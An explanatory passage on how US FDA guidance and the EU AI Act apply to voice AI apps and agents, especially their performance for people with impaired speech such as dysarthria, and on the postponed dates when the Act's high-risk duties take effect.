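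The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence of safety before a company sells software intended to diagnose or treat a disorder. Khawaja warns that the makers of many voice apps avoid this by describing them as "wellness" products. Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends that developers of AI medical devices report performance for relevant groups of patients, which could include people with dysarthria. Developers are not legally required to follow FDA guidance.

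The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that represent the systems' users, and to check those data for bias. The instructions must also state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. An agent that sorts emergency calls would probably be high-risk, as would many agents that count as medical devices, but an ordinary wellness chatbot might not be. The Act does not name dysarthria, aphasia or dialect, but a regulator could still reasonably ask how a hotline agent performs for callers with impaired speech.

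An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency calls, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.
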